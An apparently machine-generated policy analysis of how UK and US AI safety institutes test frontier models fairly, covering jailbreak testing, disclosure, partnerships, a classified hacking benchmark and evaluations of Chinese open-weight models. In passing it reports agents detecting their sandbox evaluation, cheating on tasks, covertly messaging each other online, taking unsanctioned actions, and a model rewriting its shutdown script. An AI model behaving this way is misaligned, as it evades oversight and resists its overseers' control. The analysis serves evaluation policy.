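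AISI could estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a British team finds 12 weaknesses and an American team finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The American team has found a third of the weaknesses the British team found. If it was equally likely to find any weakness, it has found about a third of them all, so the total is about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, which leaves about 12. In general, when the teams find *a* and *b* weaknesses and share *m*, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious weaknesses. British and American testers both worked on Anthropic's filters, so they could have made such an estimate if they had searched separately.

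Another measure is how much work the next successful attack takes. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account. This is better evidence than a repeat of the old attacks, especially as the testers had been gaining experience. The measure is less useful for comparing rivals, because a company that revealed less to the testers might look safer for that reason alone. OpenAI had switched off its account bans and shown AISI information that outsiders don't have, which made some failures much easier to find.

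Replacing a used attack may be getting easier. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute could use such a method to produce two batches of attacks, giving developers one for repairs and keeping the other for scoring. The batches would have to differ enough that training filters on one didn't simply teach them to recognise the method.

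### Whether to tell a company's rivals

A weakness in one company's model may also exist in another's, and a criminal who finds it could exploit it in either, whichever company AISI tested first. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025, considers how far the rules for disclosing software flaws can apply to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report flaws. They left open how companies should work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another.

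Standardised reports would help. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that each report name the affected system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and measure how often it produces a harmful answer, partly so that others can recognise flaws that transfer between systems. Little of this seems to be in place for outside researchers. In August 2026 AI Frontiers argued that these researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

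AISI does have such contacts, and giving developers equal information would seem to require warning them all. But a warning sent before the first company has finished its repair gives more people, including competitors, the means to attack that company. It may also reveal how the company's safeguards work. Anthropic says testers tailored some attacks to its specific defences. Describing those attacks to a rival would reveal something about Anthropic's design while doing little for the rival's own users. Companies that expected AISI to pass on such details would probably share less with it.

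AISI could avoid much of this by trying the attack on the other companies' models itself and telling each company only about its own model's failure. Each developer would learn what it needs to fix without learning whose model failed first. AISI could do this without special access if the model is already on sale. However, the institute's internal information barriers would make this harder, because staff who know one company's weaknesses may not belong to the group that tests another's, and someone would need permission to share the attack with that group.

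The order of testing would then affect the scores. If AISI finds 12 attacks on one company's model and later tries all of them on a second company's model, the second company faces a harder test and also receives more help. A fair comparison would require running every attack on both models before either company fixed anything, and launch dates rarely allow that. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* confirms that AISI's findings feed into its daily contacts with AI companies, but does not explain how the institute divides those findings among competitors.

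### Research partners that also take the test

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which agreed a three-year partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which is not legally binding, the company gives AISI priority technical access to its best models and shares more technical information with it. The agreement also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of the Gemini model for England's school curriculum. DSIT may therefore become a customer of a company that AISI tests. The two sides stated that the partnership would neither advantage nor disadvantage Google DeepMind in competitive processes, but this statement appears among the terms on government purchasing, with no mention of safety tests.

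Kahn asked Google DeepMind whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models (*Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, 2025). William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, did not answer directly. He said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, looked at future questions rather than present models, and involved no payment. He also said that the researchers would publish their results.

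His answer is fairly convincing for the planned research on jobs and on the emotional effects of chatbots, which has little to do with tests of hacking or biology. It is less convincing for research on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because AISI examines safeguards of that kind. Isaac and Larter (2025) add in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company is working with AISI on more robust evaluations of AI models. People who help design a test learn what scores well on it, even if they never see the final questions.

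The Microsoft partnership, announced in May 2026, is even more directly connected to the tests. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* says the two organisations will develop methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. The work includes testing Microsoft's own frontier models, according to the company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft is therefore helping to develop methods for the kind of test its own products will take. Publishing the joint methods would let competitors catch up, but Microsoft would already have known them for months. AISI could reduce that advantage by giving the draft methods to every developer it tests on the same day, and by writing the scored items without help from any company.

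AISI reports that the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the more than £27 million raised for the Alignment Project, AISI's programme of research grants, with further support from Microsoft. The money supports 60 projects in eight countries and does not pay for model tests, but a fifth of the funding for a flagship programme is a lot to receive from a company whose products the institute judges.

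So far AISI has been willing to publish results that embarrass its partners. In its August 2026 account of agents that went beyond their instructions, it listed 19 actions against real people and organisations, and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These reports are some evidence against favouritism, but AISI publishes only a selection of its results, and outsiders cannot see the rest.

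The best argument for collaboration is that AISI would otherwise have much less to test. Companies submit models voluntarily, and they give more to testers who offer something in return. AISI says that non-public tools and safeguard details from OpenAI and Anthropic improved its evaluations. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaboration can yield more than a single test before launch. An institute that returned a score and refused to discuss it might treat all developers equally, but it might also get no more access than a paying customer.

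Collaboration doesn't guarantee AISI access to models before release, however. Anthropic had worked closely with AISI for well over a year when it launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute the model, possibly because of the US administration's request. AISI could at least offer the same partnership terms to every developer that submits a model, but large companies would still benefit more, because few small ones can spare engineers for weekly meetings.

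### Leaks through the model being tested

AISI usually runs agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what they can reach. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The researchers put it in one of their sandboxes with almost no outside connection and told it to find out all it could about where it was and why it was there.

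The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also found the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for its research, and used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

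AISI did not report that anything reached a developer, and an agent with an ordinary task has less reason to explore its environment. But an agent sends what it finds to the underlying model as text, so if that model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives whatever settings and file names the agent has read. A developer that kept logs could learn what AISI had been studying and perhaps guess what it would test next. A non-logging guarantee would have to cover this material as well as the test items.

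The agent's discoveries could also distort the score. It used its knowledge of AISI's work to conclude that it was being tested, which suggests that the institute's growing openness makes its tests easier to recognise. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately perform badly. Removing every identifying detail may not help, because an unusually empty computer is also a sign of a test. A model can also distort a result without knowing who is testing it, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

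A week later AISI discovered the incident in which agents used their open internet access to leave messages and accounts for one another. The institute had not prepared for such an incident. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had stated that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. According to UK AISI, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Some of the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

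In August the institute said it was building finer controls on what agents can reach online, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it announced that it had made security changes to its frontier evaluations and that more work remained.

Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. This closes one route for leaks, but a model that can't download its usual tools may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. If AISI allowed internet access for one company's model but not another's, the two scores would not be comparable.

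## The United States: voluntary agreements and a classified benchmark

The American centre, like AISI, relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily. Since June 2026, a second system has developed alongside it. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models have crossed a threshold of hacking ability. The models' developers have no right to see the result.

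### Agreements with five companies

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

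Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also joined on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Officials described the terms only in outline. The centre may test models before and after release, do research with the companies and suggest improvements, which the companies are free to ignore. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

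The announcement does not cover how long each company grants access, whether the company may log the centre's prompts, or what feedback it gets in return. A spokesperson said only that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A competitor can't tell whether the renegotiation put all five companies on the same terms or gave each its own.

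By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the total down by company. A company that had been through fifteen evaluations would know much more about how the government tests than one that had been through two.

Meta was not among the five, although Semafor listed it in August with the companies the White House was about to brief on its new testing rules. Neither were Cohere, which has a memorandum with the British government, or the smaller American laboratories. Chinese developers have no agreement either, but the centre can download and test their open-weight models without one.

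### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the new system. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the section doesn't name the centre.

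Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which the order does not define. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark covers only hacking, so any tests for biological weapons still depend on the centre's agreements.

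Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press accounts usually describe them as 30 days before public release. A company that gave its partners the model a month before the public could therefore give it to the government two months before the public. There is no minimum, so a company could offer two days and still take part.

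The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the details to the framework. These requirements seem meant mainly to protect the developer's secrets. Protecting the government's test items would need further rules, such as a guarantee not to log them.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

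Under clause (c), none of this can be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under a later section, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that suspects a rival of getting better treatment can't use the order to sue.

The system may not be voluntary in practice, because a developer that knows the government can interrupt its sales has a strong reason to volunteer. Days after the order, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider how the episode affects companies' compliance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor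 that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

### A framework that few companies have read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in the last week of July to discuss details of the tests and his company's upcoming models, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

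On 4 August the White House went through the final text with the companies it had invited. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios also reports that nobody could scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that had sent in changes have been working largely from memory. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said that "unclassified" doesn't oblige the government to "broadcast" a document to everyone.

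The public account of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies would review the models. During the review, the government would keep them in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log every access in detail. The companies heard that the government would like to receive models as close to release as possible.

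The framework does not cover open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Their developers avoid a delay but miss whatever the government tells closed-model companies about their models' weaknesses.

The vague definition is hardest on developers just below the top. One source described it to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". OpenAI can be fairly sure that its next model meets the definition, but a smaller company can't, and if nobody has briefed it, it may not know whom to ask. Semafor reported industry concern that smaller companies would stay out of the reviews simply because they knew too little about the process. The administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

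The coalition in that headline consists of 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public Citizen. In their letter of 9 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, they accept that the government may have to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security. But they argue that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and may entrench the largest ones. Stan (2026) makes much the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

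I think the coalition is right about most of the document.

 

Nobody can raise or lower a score by reading the rules on how to apply, what protections a developer gets and what feedback it can expect. But a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it.

Members of Congress have also objected. In August, a group of senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and asked for a clear public framework (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

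On 7 August the legal group Protect Democracy (2026) filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the list of participants and the terms of participation, and it then sued four agencies for them. The group says in its complaint that new models are already going through the review. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of a history of using regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

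### What classification protects

A classified benchmark is well protected against the usual leaks. Its items don't circulate on the web, and officials who pass them on risk prosecution. If the government runs the model in its own secure environment, as the framework seems to intend, it also doesn't need a guarantee that the developer won't log the test items.

The developer then bears the risk, because it has to trust the government with a commercially valuable unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

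A developer can learn something about a secret benchmark from each verdict. Suppose a developer has 15 saved versions of a model, ranked by hacking ability, and wants the strongest one that avoids designation. It asks about the middle version, then about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After four answers it has found that version without seeing a test item or a score. This assumes that the benchmark gives consistent results and that the NSA answers every request. The NSA could prevent this kind of search by limiting the number of requests per model, and the preference for models close to release also makes it harder.

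Secrecy does more harm when the test gives a wrong result. On a benchmark of 100 equally hard tasks with a threshold of 50, a model with a true success rate of 45% would reach the threshold by luck nearly one time in five. A developer that learns only that its model is covered can't tell whether the score was due to chance, a broken task or the model's real ability.

Errors that make a model look safer than it is are worse for the public, and developers have no reason to report them, even if they can see every task. If ten of the 100 tasks are faulty and no model can solve them, a model that should score 52 will score about 47 and avoid designation. A right to contest results would therefore mainly correct errors that hurt companies. Correcting errors that make a model look safe would require a checker with no stake in the launch.

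Rivals are in an even weaker position. The order doesn't require the NSA to publish each model's attempts and token budget, as AISI did for Claude Mythos Preview, or to test every model with the same effort.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues instead for standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Taylor, who established the centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, has a good point about verification, but a public hacking benchmark would soon end up in training data. The government could publish the scoring rules, the budgets and a few retired tasks while keeping the live tasks secret.

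### Whether clearances decide who gets feedback

American rules generally allow officials to share classified information only with people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Clearances normally go to US citizens, and a company needs separate approval to keep classified documents on its premises. A developer with defence contracts is likely to have cleared staff and approved premises, while a start-up or a laboratory with mostly foreign researchers may have neither.

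The phrase "as appropriate" could therefore lead to unequal feedback even if every official meant to be fair. If the NSA found the same weakness in two companies' models, it could explain the details to one company's cleared staff but tell the other, if it had no cleared staff, only that a problem exists. The favoured companies would mostly be the large ones that already had agreements with the centre, and MeriTalk notes that major technology firms had also recently made deals with the Pentagon.

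This is an inference from how clearances work, and how much it matters in practice is unknown. In August the White House official did not immediately give Reuters details of how the government would report results. Clearances may also help the large companies less than they appear to, because a cleared employee is not allowed to share the details with an uncleared engineer who has to make the repair.

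The government could narrow the gap by writing an unclassified summary of each result in a fixed format and giving each tested developer the summary of its own results. It could also sponsor clearances for a few people at each company that submits a model. Both take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

### Trusted partners and an outside assessor

Early access to a leading model is valuable, especially to companies that sell security software. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Axios reported in August that it was unclear who would qualify or whether foreign governments could. Some candidates also compete with the developer. Microsoft, for example, defends a large share of the world's office computers and builds its own AI models. It could qualify on security grounds for early access to a rival's model and learn a good deal about it before launch.

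The developer has a say in the choice, which gives it some protection. But it may prefer partners that are good customers, and the government may prefer companies it already works with, even if others need the warning more.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu addresses both this problem and the lack of outside checks. Liu mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch its errors.

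Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment.

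Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A bank or a power company could then see whether it qualifies, and a developer could see whether a competitor does. This part seems easier to defend than the first because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the test.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the bigger problem. If the assessor needs ten of the 30 days to repeat part of the test, either the original testers lose a third of their time or the launch is delayed. More people would also see the test items.

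The centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors could still catch a faulty task or an uneven token budget, and they would have no reason to ignore errors that make a model look safe. The developer still could not see its own result unless the agencies chose to share it.

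### The centre's independence and its silence

While the national security agencies were building their benchmark, the Commerce Department's centre was losing directors and its public voice. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026).

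Anthropic's rivals might reasonably have worried about a testing body led by a former Anthropic employee. Conflict-of-interest rules can address this, for instance by keeping the director out of decisions about his old employer. If officials removed him because of a quarrel with Anthropic, the company has more reason to worry than its rivals had.

In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, but Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship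 in Chinese models.

The pause treats American companies equally in one sense, because none has its failures exposed. But it also leaves them without a public record to check how the government treated their rivals, and customers have to rely on what each developer chooses to reveal about its own tests.

The White House has since become more involved in managing the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials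 told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Critics told the news agency they feared the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head. Test results are of little use if nobody in power reads them, and an office with the president's attention may find it easier to persuade a reluctant company to hand over a model.

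The same White House also negotiates with the companies, hears from their chief executives and has restricted one company's product. An official who reports a bad result to it can't know whether it will use the result to make a safety decision or to bargain with the company. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but with the reports stopped, the public would have little chance of noticing if someone did. Publishing even the date of each test, the model's name and a one-line finding would make it harder to change findings unnoticed, though testers would have to wait until launch to name an unreleased model.

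The centre still publishes methods. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Any developer can read the draft and comment on it until 22 February, including those that the White House did not invite in August.

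## British and American tests of Chinese open-weight models

American developers can refuse to submit a model or limit what testers do with it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of GLM) give up that control when they publish a model's weights (its parameters).

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai therefore received none of the test items. But CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its private items left its control only when it tested the American models. If an American company logged those items and trained on them, later comparisons would favour that company. No evidence suggests that this has happened.

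Chinese developers also don't get the benefits of an agreement. CAISI compared Z.ai's published claims with its own results and commented on the differences, but its report contains no reply from Z.ai. NIST's announcement about DeepSeek's flaws mentions no private warning like the one OpenAI got about ChatGPT Agent. A warning would have helped DeepSeek less than it helped OpenAI, because DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

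Governments still have a good reason to test these models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

### The main comparisons

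| Chinese models and tester | Unpublished test material | American models compared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (CAISI, September 2025) | Some of 19 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, December 2025) | None of the eight ability benchmarks | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | Two of nine benchmarks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
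| GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | One software benchmark, plus tests of safeguards and security | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI, July 2026) | AISI's own hacking tasks and simulated networks | Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Kimi K3 (both institutes, July 2026) | AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" | "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" |

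NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first and harshest of these evaluations, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

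The result depends a lot on which American model is used for comparison. Of the four American models in the 2025 test, only OpenAI's gpt-oss has public weights. In the scores CAISI published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking ones, and Kimi K2 Thinking beats gpt-oss on seven. Chinese models trailed the best closed American models, but a business that wanted to run a model on its own machines could reasonably have preferred a Chinese one.

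### Why DeepSeek's lag was two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind.

CAISI scores models with a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimates both from the results and rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

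Results on the individual benchmarks help explain the disagreement. V4 Pro scored within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on six of the seven public benchmarks and beat it on four. It did much worse on the two held-out ones, scoring 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles.

Contamination or tuning to well-known benchmarks would produce this pattern. But V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the seventh public benchmark, a collection of hacking exercises, so it may be weaker at some kinds of work. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is evidence against the suspicion that it picked benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly.

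Public test items can help American models too. NIST examined records from the hacking benchmark Cybench and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding a solution online, and one case in which OpenAI's o3 did so. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 models.

### Equal effort and equal budgets

CAISI gave V4 Pro and the American models the same scaffold and token budgets. PortBench and the hacking exercises had a limit of a million weighted tokens. Under this weighting, the text a model writes counts in full, and the text it reads counts for much less.

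Some differences in treatment made the comparison fairer. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reproduced Z.ai's results on two public benchmarks to check that it had installed the model properly. It tested versions of the American models with the external filters switched off, because refusals would otherwise have lowered their hacking scores, but every model kept its refusal training.

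For the tests of safeguards, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded them would. This is realistic for that user, but it compares a finished product with a bare model. Filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

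An equal token budget can also favour the weaker model, because a low limit makes it look closer to the leader than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures ability by the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model. The same increase took models at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, so the gap grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours.

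A low token limit could have distorted AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI set 70 hacking tasks and allowed five attempts at each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. It still matched them when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, which is good evidence that the low limit didn't cause the result.

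The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in which each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits the best open model better than it fits DeepSeek's.

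AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. The models had equal token budgets, but their runs differed greatly in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If V4 Pro succeeded in only 5% of independent attempts, 71 attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time, though extra attempts wouldn't help if it couldn't do the task at all.

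CAISI used largely different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes work closely together and share software, so their findings aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes a large error by either less likely.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". It doesn't describe the setup, but presumably somebody else was running the model and could have seen the test items. The choice of tests would fit that, since ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is public, and AISI had already published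 a detailed description of "The Last Ones".

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

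Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. If Kimi K3 were as able as the stronger of those two, it would fall this far behind in only about one comparison in a hundred. The finding that it trailed the leaders is therefore fairly secure, even though it comes from a reduced set of tests. Its overall hacking score is less certain because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on several benchmarks.

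Small changes in method also move scores on a public test. Earlier that month, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, not 24%. Z.ai used different software to run the same benchmark on its next model, and *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that Z.ai credited the model with everything it achieved across three revisions of each task. Such differences can make a developer's score differ from a government's even when both are honest.

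TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. UK AISI had planned to test the model on the same basis as the other open models after the release, but by late October it had listed no separate post with the results.

### Testing foreign rivals of domestic companies

Eric Hartford, who makes open models, thinks CAISI's 2025 evaluation was industrial policy, and in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) he calls it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objects that nobody can reproduce results from secret benchmarks and that CAISI left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. He also stresses that it found no spyware in the weights.

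The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the charge easy to believe when he said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST describes the centre as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. Congress has a similar interest. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative, and the first group of recommendations in its report is titled "Build the American Alternative".

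A motive doesn't make the measurements wrong, though. Hartford's complaint about missing open models overlooks gpt-oss. CAISI has also published results that do little to help American sellers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

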